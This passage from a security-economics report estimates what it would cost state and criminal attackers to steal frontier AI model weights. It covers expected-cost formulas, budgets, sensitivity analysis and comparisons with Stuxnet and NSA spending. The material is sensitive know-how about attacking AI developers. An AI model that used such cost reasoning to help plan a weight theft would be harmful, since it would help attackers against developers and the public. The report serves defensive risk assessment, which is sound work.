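So far every attempt has succeeded. To allow for failure, let F be the spending that the attacker makes only once, V the spending on each attempt, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. Then:

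expected cost = F + V/p

As with approaches to employees, success takes an average of 1/p attempts, and the attacker pays V for each. Dollar amounts can illustrate the example from Tan and colleagues. If the way in costs $1 million, and each follow-up attempt costs $100,000 and has a 10 percent chance of success, the expected cost is $1 million + $100,000/0.1, or $2 million. If the attacker had to pay for the way in again for each attempt, the expected cost would be $1.1 million/0.1, or $11 million.

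Failure rates can change which route is cheapest. If the $1 million contractor route in the earlier table works one time in ten, the $4.1 million exploit route works half the time, and the attacker pays in full for each attempt, the exploit route becomes cheaper. Its expected cost per success is $8.2 million, compared with $10 million for the contractor route.

The value of p for a whole operation can be low even when each step is likely to work. If each of five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all five succeed in about 33 percent of attempts. But an attacker who fails at the first step may never pay for the fifth, so V should be the average amount spent per attempt, including attempts that end early. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) makes the simpler assumption that the attacker pays for every chosen step whether or not it works. It doesn't model an attacker who reallocates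 money after a failure, which it leaves to later work.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, p. Real attackers learn from failure, which raises p, but defenders also learn. Lenin points out that every repetition makes detection more likely, and that no attacker has the unlimited money and time to keep trying forever. Tan and colleagues assume that the chance of success never rises after a failure and drops to zero after a set number of failures.

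The formula can be useless when the chance of success falls between attempts. Suppose that p starts at 30 percent and halves after each failure. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then only about 49 percent, however many attempts they can afford. The theft therefore has no finite expected cost, but dividing by the initial 30 percent would still give a plausible number.

Detection also turns one-off items into repeated ones. An exploit, a false identity or a human source belongs in F only until a failed attempt exposes it. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt destroys the one-off items. There are on average (1 − p)/p failures before a success, so:

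expected cost = F + V/p + dF(1 − p)/p

When d is 0, this is the original formula. When d is 1, it becomes (F + V)/p, and the attacker pays for everything again at each attempt. A developer raises d towards 1 by investigating failed intrusions thoroughly and reporting the flaws it finds to the software's makers.

### An illustrative budget

The following budget applies these rules to one route, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The inputs are invented but informed by the preceding prices. They give the full cost, so states would pay less.

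| Component | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 0.64 | 4 | 20 |
| Human sources | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Labour | 0.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Total for one attempt | 1.24 | 8.8 | 43 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost if everything is paid again | 2.5 | 29 | 430 |

The low, central and high exploit figures are for four exploits at $160,000, $1 million and $5 million each. The low price is close to the average in the Williams case, and the high price is the bottom of Crowdfense's range for iPhones. The low labour figure, $500,000, pays for one specialist for 20 months at $300,000 a year, which would be plausible only with a lot of help from AI agents. The central labour figure pays for 20 person-years at $200,000 each, and the high figure pays for 60 person-years at $300,000 each.

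One attempt costs about 35 times as much in the high column as in the low one. Including failed attempts raises the ratio to more than 170. The last row assumes that the attacker must replace everything after each failure. If the exploits and infrastructure survived, and the attacker paid again only for human sources and labour, the low, central and high results would be about $1.8 million, $19 million and $232 million. Assuming total loss adds $10 million to the central figure, which is more than one attempt costs in that column.

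More than two-thirds of the estimate of about $29 million comes from the guess that seven attempts in ten fail. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much each of these assumptions contributes to it.

### Which input matters most

The analyst can find out which input deserves more research by changing one at a time and holding the others at their central values. The table shows the resulting expected cost in millions of dollars, compared with a baseline of $29.3 million, assuming the attacker pays for everything again after each failure.

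| Input changed | Low-cost value | High-cost value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 17.6 | 88.0 | 70.4 |
| Exploits | 18.1 | 82.7 | 64.5 |
| Labour | 17.7 | 76.0 | 58.3 |
| Human sources | 27.8 | 37.7 | 9.8 |
| Infrastructure | 28.5 | 35.0 | 6.5 |

The chance of success affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Exploits at least have price lists, and labour has pay scales. RAND's feasibility scores assume an average company, so they cannot be used to estimate the chance of success against a hardened developer.

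The expected cost is most sensitive to the probability p when p is small. Lowering p from 0.3 to 0.2 adds about $15 million, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds $88 million. Most experts probably can't tell a 10 percent chance from a 5 percent one, so their cost estimates can differ by a factor of two even if they agree on every component price.

The table may understate the importance of human sources because it changes only one input at a time. An attacker who pays more for a source presumably expects a better chance of success, but the table varies the price while holding p constant. If replacing a $500,000 source with a $3 million one raised p from 0.3 to 0.5, the cost of an attempt would rise to $11.3 million, but the expected cost would fall to $22.6 million.

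### What the extremes leave out

The $2.5 million and $430 million results each require all five inputs to be extreme in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently, that is very unlikely. Some will usually be above their central values while others are below, so the errors partly cancel.

The common remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst specifies a distribution for each input, meaning how likely its different values are. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often different totals occur.

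The illustrative budget has five inputs with three possible values each, so there are only 243 combinations and the distribution of totals can be calculated exactly. Assume that the inputs vary independently, and that each low or high value has a 20 percent probability and each central value 60 percent. The lowest and highest totals then each occur about once in 3,000 draws. The middle 80 percent of results run from about $17 million to $113 million, so the top of the range is now less than seven times the bottom.

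The simulation gives a median of about $38 million and an average of $62 million, both above the $29 million that came from the central values. The average is pulled up by high results, which lie much further from the centre than the low ones. Adding the most likely value of each part does not give the most likely total, and the sum can fall far short of the average.

These results assume that the components vary independently, which is doubtful here. A harder target needs more expensive exploits, takes more labour and gives the attacker a lower chance of success. Suppose that the strength of the developer's defences alone determines all three, while human sources and infrastructure still vary independently. The middle 80 percent then runs from about $4 million to $388 million, which restores nearly all of the range that the simulation removed.

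A different shared cause would have the opposite effect. If the main difference is between careful attackers who spend a lot and careless ones who spend little, high spending goes with a high chance of success. An attempt at $43 million with a 50 percent chance has an expected cost of $86 million, and one at $1.24 million with a 10 percent chance has an expected cost of $12.4 million. The range of expected costs is then narrower than it would be if the inputs were independent.

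Both causes probably operate, but pricing each security level separately can remove much of the first, because it fixes the strength of the defences. The second is a reason to price each type of attacker separately too. A single distribution for "the cost of stealing a frontier model" mixes different targets and attackers, and most of its width comes from that mixing.

### Recorded assumptions and expert estimates

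*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest published example of this kind of work for AI and cyberattacks, but it estimates damage instead of the attacker's costs. It models nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. The team then estimated how access to AI would change each factor.

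The models use up to 14 broad stages, such as gaining initial access or moving through the network. The modelers considered attack trees but rejected them because a tree describes one particular network, data at that level are scarce, and experts would have had to supply too many numbers. An analyst pricing an attack on a named developer does want to describe one network, so the first objection matters less, but the other two still apply in full.

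Every number in the models has a recorded basis. For the baseline without AI, the team drew on case studies, incident data and published statistics, and a specialist reviewed each model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this review in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three, and he objected to all three. A result from one reviewer is very weak evidence, but the test is easy to run and would work just as well on a list of exploit prices.

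To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The participants worked on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between those two, and their reasons. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to give 50 such sets of answers for this one model.

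Experts can mean different things by "low". The true value may almost never fall below one expert's low estimate but fall below another's one time in five. The illustrative budget ignores this difference, but the team asked experts how confident they were and used that confidence to fit a distribution to each answer. For quantities, it chose a PERT distribution, whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the limits and m is the most likely value. If the low and high values in the illustrative budget were firm limits, this formula would put the average cost of one attempt at about $13.2 million, 50% more than the $8.8 million from the central values.

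Each round of the simulation draws all its values from one expert's answers. Someone who thinks attackers are very capable at one stage probably thinks so at the others, and mixing that person's answers with a sceptic's would make the errors cancel out too much. This accounts for one shared cause, the expert's general outlook. For others, such as the attacker's skill, the companion paper suggests adding the cause to the model as a factor that influences several steps. Where nobody can identify the cause, it suggests copulas, mathematical functions that link several distributions without changing the individual distributions. The team left copulas out of its cyber models for simplicity.

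The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, while a quantity has no upper limit. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wide ranges, as unsure experts should, but others gave narrow ones. Because a cost estimate consists mostly of quantities, we should expect similarly large disagreement about it.

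For the other eight models, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On the one model that people had also estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and its five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the people did. An analyst who asked an AI model like this for a price range could therefore get one that was too low and too narrow, although newer AI models may do better.

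Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They expect their method to understate rare, very large losses because they asked experts about averages rather than extremes. They also treat some linked factors as independent. For example, more attackers would presumably try a type of attack that succeeded more often, but the models leave this out.

In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues explain that they modeled probability rather than cost because estimating cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into a single unit. They regard the two approaches as complementary. An estimate built from component prices requires that conversion, most visibly in assigning a wage to operator time, and it also requires the probabilities.

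Their simulation covers uncertainty about the inputs but not luck. An expected cost also leaves out luck, because it averages over many imaginary campaigns. Even if every central value in the illustrative budget were right, an attacker would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding at the first attempt, for $8.8 million, and a 24 percent chance of needing at least five attempts, for $44 million or more. An attacker who wanted a 90 percent chance of success would need enough money for seven attempts, or about $62 million, which is more than twice the expected cost.

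## What the prices miss when the attacker is a state

The illustrative budget assumes that the attacker buys every item for this one theft. RAND objects to cost-based estimates because leading intelligence services rarely start from nothing. It gives the example of a claim that a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An agency that routinely builds, maintains and reuses such tools pays far less than the full cost for one more operation. RAND gives this as one of several reasons why experts may be underestimating the threat.

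Suppose an agency spends $20 million on a capability and uses it in 40 operations. Each operation's share is $0.5 million, but the agency has already spent that money. If it runs one more operation, it risks exposing the capability.

If each operation has a 2 percent chance of exposing the capability, and a replacement costs another $20 million, the expected loss per operation is $0.4 million. Adding each operation's $0.5 million share of the original cost gives $0.9 million. This addition is valid only if something other than exposure, such as a planned change in the targets' software, limits the capability to 40 operations. If the agency expects 40 uses because it thinks somebody will discover the capability after about that many, the $0.5 million already includes the expected loss from exposure.

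The saving depends on how many operations share the cost of a capability. RAND thinks the top states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so they could reach 40 uses within months. OC5 operations are the few that those states give the highest priority. If only four of them use a $20 million capability, the cost is $5 million each. The saving may therefore be smallest for the attacks that SL5 is meant to stop, unless the agency can reuse tools from its routine work.

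### Risking a rare capability

A hardened developer is more likely than an ordinary company to notice an intrusion. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the expected loss rises to $2 million.

Replacement cost is a fair measure of the loss only if the agency can replace the capability. If the capability is its only way into targets whose secrets it values at $500 million, a 10 percent risk of losing it is an expected loss of $50 million, two and a half times what it cost to develop. The agency would probably save it for those targets, unless it valued the model weights at more than $50 million and had no other way to get them.

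Exposure can also help rivals. According to RAND, a Chinese group acquired an NSA exploit called EpMe and was using it at least four years before its public discovery. Exposure can also alert targets to a whole type of attack, as Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, explains in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges that journalists attribute to the United States and Israel, made the damage look like a series of accidents, and Iran even dismissed some of its own scientists. Smeets says Iranian engineers will suspect a cyberattack at once the next time centrifuges fail.

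Saving a capability for later is also risky, because a leak or a routine software update can make it useless. In 2017 the Vault 7 leak showed that the CIA held zero-days for iPhones, Android phones, the main desktop operating systems, routers and browsers. An agency that fears such a loss has less reason to wait. RAND thinks that flaws an attacker finds itself generally stay secret longer than purchased ones, so agencies with their own researchers can wait longer.

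### Powers that nobody sells

Some of a state's advantages have no price because no market sells them. The best-known example is China's 2021 *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said the rules require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. He said they also set severe penalties for sharing the information with almost anyone else. RAND says the government learns of flaws before the product's maker does, and expects it to have access to most zero-days reported from China before a patch exists.

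Unlike the flaws an agency finds for itself, these have already been reported and will probably be patched, so each is useful only briefly, but the state keeps receiving new ones. If it receives 100 useful reports a year and each flaw works for 60 days, it has about 16 usable flaws at any time. It still has to pay specialists to turn the reports into exploits, but it pays nothing for the discoveries. A developer that installs patches on the day they appear shortens the 60 days but cannot protect itself before a patch exists.

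Other attackers can get early notice of flaws too. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Nevo points out that a capable attacker, state or not, could break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to companies. It would pay for one intrusion and then receive new zero-days for as long as the access lasted.

RAND notes that a state may also compel a supplier by law or reach a secret agreement with it, instead of breaking in. The estimate then excludes exploits, bribes and most of the operator time, leaving legal work and the risk that someone at the supplier reveals the arrangement. This works only with suppliers that the state can compel or persuade, so an analyst should record which governments have authority over each company with a path to the weights.

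The price of interception equipment can be a poor guide to how difficult interception is. By 1947 the Soviet Union was using an infrared beam to listen to conversations from as far as 1,600 feet away. According to RAND, the materials for a rudimentary laser microphone, a later device that works similarly, now cost a few dollars. The main difficulty is getting access to a useful location, such as a building opposite the target or a cable that carries its traffic, and a state may already control such locations. Recorded traffic could include passwords, keys or the weights themselves, although encryption should make it unreadable.

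An agent already in place is also hard to price. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, passed information on chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union. A rival could not have bought a comparable source within a year at any price, because reaching such a post takes a career. The agent's training is a sunk cost, but the state risks losing years of access if it uses the agent to steal weights and the developer finds out.

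### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

RAND considers breaking a foundational encryption scheme very costly and expects only a few states to manage it. A state that succeeded could use the weakness 10,000 times a year. If breaking the scheme cost $1 billion and the state used the weakness at that rate for five years, each use would cost $20,000. A one in 100,000 chance of exposure each time would add $10,000 per use.

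Such a secret can last for many years. Academics published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that undermined most ciphers of its day, in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, already knew of it then, so no price list from the years in between could have included it.

In a current case, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5, 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact timing of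 the discoveries.

The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government for defensive purposes, so at least one state learned of them without buying anything. Three days before the joint statement, the NSA (2026) had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and confirmed that the discoveries affect some systems now in use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat, but that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

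Public information is not enough to price a state's secret methods for breaking cryptography. Without knowing the methods, outsiders cannot estimate what it would cost to reproduce them or tell which of a developer's defences depend on the affected algorithms. One weakness might also defeat several defences that look independent, if they all rely on the same algorithm to encrypt data or verify identities. Until a developer has replaced its older cryptography, its estimate should include a separate case in which the attacker can break that cryptography.

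The two separate discoveries also suggest that the knowledge may not stay rare. The companies themselves point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. The earlier results in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) were different. They weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, but they affected no system in production, and publishing them gave defenders the same information as attackers.

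A deadline for replacing the cryptography lowers the cost of using a secret weakness in it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Suppose a state values a weakness at $100 million a year and had expected to use it for five more years. A 10 percent risk of exposure would cost the state an expected $50 million. If all its targets will switch within six months, the same risk costs $5 million, so the state has a reason to use the weakness more freely before then.

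Switching will not remove all of the value. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so a state that recorded a transfer of encrypted weights might read them even after the developer had switched, although the model would be older by then. The NSA also warns that some hardware checks its own software with algorithms that are difficult to update. Developers may have to replace that hardware, which is a particular concern at SL4, where the most important protections depend on hardware.

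### Two zero-days or fifty

RAND treats access to zero-days at scale as a separate method of attack from finding or buying them individually. An attacker with fifty zero-days can look at the developer's defences and choose which to use, instead of having to find a place where two are enough. RAND warns that an attacker with many zero-days can defeat software-based monitoring and modest layered defences that would stop an attacker with only a few.

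A simple model shows why multiplying the price per exploit by the number of exploits does not measure this threat. Suppose a developer chooses from 100 products to build its layers of defence, using a different product for each layer. The attacker holds exploits for a random selection of the 100 and needs one for every product the developer uses.

| | Attacker with 2 exploits | Attacker with 50 exploits |
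|---|---|---|
| Price at $500,000 each | $1 million | $25 million |
| Chance of having both exploits for two layers | 0.02% | 25% |
| Chance of having all four exploits for four layers | 0% | 5.9% |

Fifty exploits cost 25 times as much as two but are 1,225 times as likely to open both layers of a two-layer defense. An attacker with fifty could also get into about one in 17 developers with four layers, which is impossible with only two exploits. Real attackers would do better than these estimates, because they collect exploits for widely used products and can develop one for a layer they can't yet open.

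A large collection also makes the loss of any one exploit less serious. Losing one of fifty barely reduces what the agency can do, while losing one of two may end its access to several targets. The agency can also use spare exploits to disable monitoring, which lowers the chance of detection. In the expected-cost formula, the attacker therefore has a higher chance of success and less to lose from a failure, even if the price of each exploit stays the same.

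Fifty zero-days would be a large number compared with public counts. RAND cites a Google count of about 30 a year that outsiders have caught in use since 2014, although the true total is higher. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether access at scale is feasible. Software exploits also can't directly get past a guard or a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.

### What holds states back

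States also have costs that a price list omits. Smeets, in *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, argued in November 2016 that nobody knew the answer and few people understood what drives the cost. He identified four things that lower it: programmers make fewer mistakes with practice, teams standardise and specialise, attackers reuse existing malicious software, and lessons from one tool help with others. The Shamoon virus, which wiped 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, had at least four significant coding errors, but later Iranian software seemed more carefully written.

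Smeets weighed these savings against better defences, scarce staff and the need to keep producing new tools. Unlike an ageing tank, a cyber weapon can lose its effect suddenly when somebody patches the flaw it exploits. A state therefore has to pay for continuous development, including tools it may never use. Smeets proposed listing the tasks involved. Robert Harney and colleagues had done this in 2006 for building a first nuclear weapon, and listed almost 200 tasks.

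Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, replied the next month that the cost was probably higher than Smeets's account implied. Lin explained in *Oft-Neglected Cost Drivers of Cyber Weapons* that almost all of the cost goes to research and development, and that a small change in a target's configuration can make a weapon useless. States therefore cannot spread the cost over as many targets as they can with conventional weapons.

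Lin was writing about military attacks, but his argument limits how far RAND's applies to any target with unusual systems. Suppose $12 million of the $20 million capability works almost anywhere, and the other $8 million pays for work on one developer's systems. Spread over 40 operations, the general part costs $0.3 million per operation, so this theft costs $8.3 million. RAND's marginal-cost warning applies most strongly to common software, and much less to a developer's own cluster software or specialised hardware.

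Lin also counted the cost of preparing for attacks that never happen. A state does not know in advance which targets it will want, so it has to establish access to many that it never attacks. If it spends $1 million on each of ten companies and later steals from two, the preparation costs $5 million per theft. He added that the same intelligence service supports many other national needs, so it is hard to decide how much of its budget to include. Neither he nor Smeets offered figures for these costs.

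Skilled people are scarce even for rich governments. Smeets quoted a military cyber commander who said the main problem was "people, people, people". Programmers can move easily to better-paid private jobs. Smeets's 2022 book *No Shortcuts: Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force* starts from the puzzle that many governments had founded cyber commands but relatively few had used them for attacks. In the interview with Hear This Idea, he said some commands, including those in Germany and the Netherlands, need a parliamentary mandate to operate. A command that is not allowed even to spy in peacetime has trouble recruiting, training and keeping good staff.

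This evidence is mainly about military units that disrupt or destroy systems. Intelligence services have hacked for espionage since at least the 1980s and are more likely to steal model weights. They may avoid many of the legal barriers Smeets describes, but they compete for the same people and have to choose among many targets.

The central column of the illustrative budget shows how much it matters how staff are costed. One attempt costs $8.8 million from scratch. A state that already owns the infrastructure and three of the four $1 million exploits still pays $1 million for the last exploit, $0.5 million for human sources and $4 million for labour. If the attempt has a 50 percent chance of exposing the state's three exploits, the expected loss adds $1.5 million. The total is $7 million, a saving of only about 20 percent.

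The agency already pays its staff salaries, but their labour still has a cost because they could be working on another target. Leaving that cost out would give an estimate of $3 million. If the agency has to give up an operation worth $10 million to free the staff, the real labour cost is $10 million, and the theft costs more than in the original budget. Competing priorities can therefore protect a developer even from an agency with ample money, but only until the agency's leaders decide that the weights matter more.

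AI may ease the staff shortage. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that AI was making sophisticated cyber capabilities cheaper and more accessible, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Cheaper labour helps weaker attackers catch up with states in finding flaws and running operations, but it does not give them an agent who joined the target years ago or legal power over a supplier.

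Diplomatic damage is the hardest cost to put in dollars. The United States has publicly accused China of stealing intellectual property, and China has made similar accusations in return. An accusation alone may cost little, but sanctions or retaliation could cost far more than the intrusion. A state suffers this damage only if somebody detects the theft and identifies the thief, and the best-resourced state attacks rarely become public, according to RAND's experts. Some operations also need political approval. Until 2018, an operation like Stuxnet needed the US president's consent, according to Smeets.

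### Where the full cost fits

Full cost is a good estimate for an attacker that has few existing tools and does not plan to repeat the operation, such as a company attempting a single theft, a new criminal group or a state just starting a hacking programme. These attackers may pay less if they hire a contractor that has already spread the cost of its tools over other customers. In that case, the contractor's fee is the better estimate.

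Established criminal groups fall between new attackers and leading states. They reuse software, servers and experienced staff, so full cost overstates what they spend on common steps. But they usually lack a state's legal powers and long-placed agents, so full cost is still a reasonable guide to what they spend on the specialised steps that a hardened developer forces them to take.

For leading intelligence services, full cost is a rough upper limit only on spending for things that money can replace. Reusable tools and existing access can make one more operation cost far less, while the value of an irreplaceable source, a secret cryptographic weakness or a scarce team can push the real cost above full cost. An estimate for such a service should price the work specific to the developer, then add operator time and the expected loss from exposure. It should list legal powers and secret capabilities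 separately, without a price, because pricing them at zero would make them look free and omitting them would make the developer look safer than it is.

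## Checking the total against known operations and budgets

A sum of component prices can omit an expensive item and still look complete. An analyst can check for this by comparing the total with the known costs of whole operations or hacking programmes. If several comparable operations cost ten times the estimate, the analyst has probably forgotten something or priced it too low.

In the illustrative budget, an attacker starting from nothing spends $8.8 million on each attempt against a hardened developer and about $29 million for each success. Comparable operations are hard to find. The public figures cover sabotage, the yearly spending of agencies that already own their tools, or contractors' fees for breaking into weakly defended targets. Each figure can test part of the estimate once the analyst has worked out what it includes.

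### What Stuxnet cost

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, estimated in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the Stuxnet sabotage and that Iran spent tens of millions on defence. Both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so she doubted that either worried much about the cost.

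Most of the attackers' money went on intelligence. They had to learn how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) explains that people generally pass on such knowledge in person and don't store it on computers, so the attackers needed spies on the ground. Skilled labour dominated the costs on both sides, and for the attackers it included nuclear engineers as well as hackers. The operation delayed Iran's programme by less than three months.

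An analyst who priced Stuxnet as ten programmers working for four years at $200,000 a year each would have arrived at $8 million. Even the low end of Slayton's range, $200 million, is 25 times that. Lin also lists test facilities among the costs that estimates tend to miss, because operators may need to try a weapon on the same kind of equipment the target uses before deploying it.

Other estimates for Stuxnet run from $100 million to $2 billion. The low figure comes from Costin Raiu, then at Kaspersky, in IBTimes UK's *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog*. The high figure is hearsay. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, a source told the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that former CIA director Michael Hayden had put development at $1 billion to $2 billion. Raiu and another security researcher,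 Mikko Hypponen, doubted that figure.

People may also have counted different things as part of the operation. Smeets links Stuxnet to a family of spying tools that includes Duqu and Flame, and an analyst could assign the cost of their shared work to any of them. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* reports that unnamed officials in the documentary *Zero Days* put the cost of a wider American cyber plan against Iran at hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions. Dutch intelligence reportedly recruited the engineer who got the software into the plant, at the request of the Americans and Israelis, so a count of American spending would miss whatever the Dutch paid.

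The IBTimes UK headline's comparison with IceFog has a similar problem. IceFog was a spying campaign and Stuxnet destroyed machinery, so the drop from $100 million to $10,000 is weak evidence of how far prices fell.

A thief who wants model weights doesn't have to break any machinery. Slayton considers breaking into information systems relatively cheap and physical effects expensive, so her figure doesn't justify raising the price of a weight theft to hundreds of millions of dollars. But it is a reason to check whether the estimate covers reconnaissance. The thief has to find out where the developer keeps its weights, who can reach them and what the security team watches, and employees may never have written some of that down. The illustrative budget has no separate line for reconnaissance. Ten analysts working on it for a year at $200,000 each would raise the cost of an attempt from $8.8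 million to $10.8 million, and the expected cost of a success from about $29 million to $36 million.

Slayton called her results order-of-magnitude estimates and said she had done the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed approaches, which are also part of the cost. Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed her article, thought researchers could estimate the probability of success from public breaches and war games. In March 2015, Slayton had already asked an organiser of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful breach takes. He said they didn't collect that data because recording each attempt would distract the participants, and that the exercises were too artificial to be a good source. AISI's tests of AI models now record success rates, but on networks that nobody is defending.

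### Miller's budget for a hacking force

In 2010 Charlie Miller, the researcher who sold the Linux flaw, drew up a budget for an entire national hacking force. He had spent five years at the NSA. Miller (2010), in *Kim Jong-il and me*, imagined North Korea preparing for two years to attack the United States, and listed the staff it would need:

| Work | People | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 20 | $2.9 million |
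| Writing exploits | 70 | $7.3 million |
| Breaking into well-defended targets | 60 | $5.4 million |
| Developing and testing tools | 55 | $3.65 million |
| Building and maintaining botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 280 | $17.05 million |
| Postings abroad | 20 | $0.4 million |
| Consultants and system administrators | 30 | $2.5 million |
| Management | 57 | $6.2 million |

The rows add up to $45.4 million, half a million less than Miller's total. He added $3 million for equipment and arrived at $49 million a year. *Two years and 100 mln dollars buys winning cyber army* (Chapman, 2010) reported the cost for the full two years.

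Miller's budget leaves out rent, travel, guards, health insurance, pensions, intelligence analysts and spies. It includes ten experienced people posted abroad but assigns them no cost because another agency would pay them. It also assigns no cost to attack servers because the force would use computers it had already hacked. The budget therefore excludes most of what Slayton found to be the largest expense in Stuxnet, and a government following it would have to fund those costs separately.

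He expected footholds in well-defended organisations within nine months and thorough control of most of them within 18 months, and concluded that against patient, skilled attackers "there is not much defense that is possible". This was an untested forecast from a conference talk. His observation that salaries made up 94 percent of the cost is more useful here because it is consistent with the finding that infrastructure is a small part of the total.

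An analyst checking the cost of a theft against Miller's budget should first remove the parts meant for a war. The botnets exist largely to flood other networks with traffic, and they take up almost half the staff. The first four rows, which cover 205 people at $19.25 million a year, are closer to what a thief needs. Over two years they cost $38.5 million, or about $3.9 million per target if the staff pursued ten hard targets. The illustrative budget has $8 million for the same things, exploits and labour. US prices have risen by roughly half since 2010, which closes some of the gap. But Miller never said how many hard targets there were, and with fifty the cost would be only $0.8 million each. An analyst can perhaps use the comparison to rule out a labour estimate of $100 million, but not to choose between $2 million and $8 million.

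Miller's budget supports RAND's point that building exploits in-house changes the price. His 90 flaw-finders and exploit writers cost $10.2 million a year, which would buy about ten exploits at the central price of $1 million. He expected them to cover every combination of browser and operating system within 18 months, and to find ways to crash common network equipment. If they managed even thirty exploits a year, each would cost $340,000.

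Miller also compared his plan with government cyber budgets, which he put at $56 million for North Korea, $76 million for Iran and $105 million for US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force. He cited no source for the North Korean figure, so it should carry very little weight. Leaked documents later showed that even US figures of this kind can be misleading.

### The leaked US budget

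Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a classified American intelligence budget in 2013. It includes a project called GENIE, which paid for the NSA to break into foreign computers and keep control of them through implants (hidden software or hardware). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Computer Network Operations GENIE* gives spending of $615.2 million in 2011 and a request of $651.7 million for 2013. The 2011 figure is almost six times what Miller had listed for Cyber Command a year earlier. An estimate of American spending on hacking based on Cyber Command's budget would have missed most of it, and North Korea publishes far less than the United States does.

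The best-known number in the document is $25.1 million, listed among the increases over 2012, for "additional" purchases of software flaws and for making tools harder to remove from their targets. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* treats it as the NSA's annual budget for buying flaws and calculates that it would pay for 100 to 600 exploits. But total spending on flaws could be higher than $25.1 million, because the figure is an increase, and the part of the increase spent on flaws could be lower, because it also covers the work on tools.

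The $25.1 million is also less than 4 percent of GENIE's budget, whereas exploits make up 45 percent of the illustrative budget for one attempt. The gap narrows when the tools the NSA makes itself are included. The agency designs most of its own implants, according to the *Washington Post* report excerpted in Atlantic Council's *US Spy Agencies Mounted 231 Offensive Cyber-Operations in 2011, Documents Show*. The part of GENIE called Deployable Tools, which includes the flaw purchases, came to about $329 million, or half of the 2013 request. That figure covers implants as well as exploits, so it is only roughly comparable to the 45 percent, but an analyst who took the $25.1 million as the whole cost of the NSA's tools would underestimate that cost by a factor of thirteen.

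We can check wages more directly. Pay and benefits for GENIE's 1,231 civilian staff came to about $173 million in the 2013 request, or $140,000 each. Allowing for wage growth since then, that fits the 2025 range of $120,000 to $195,000 for government specialists. Equipment took about 7 percent of the money, close to the 6 percent in Miller's plan.

### Dividing the budget by the number of operations

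American intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), a reprint of the *Post*'s report. Dividing GENIE's spending that year by 231 gives about $2.7 million per operation. But the report describes GENIE as a separate effort, so some of the 231 operations may have had other funding, and much of GENIE's money paid for access that was not counted as an operation.

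The choice of what to count changes the answer enormously:

| What is counted | Number | GENIE's budget per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with active implants, 2011 | 68,975 | $8,900 |
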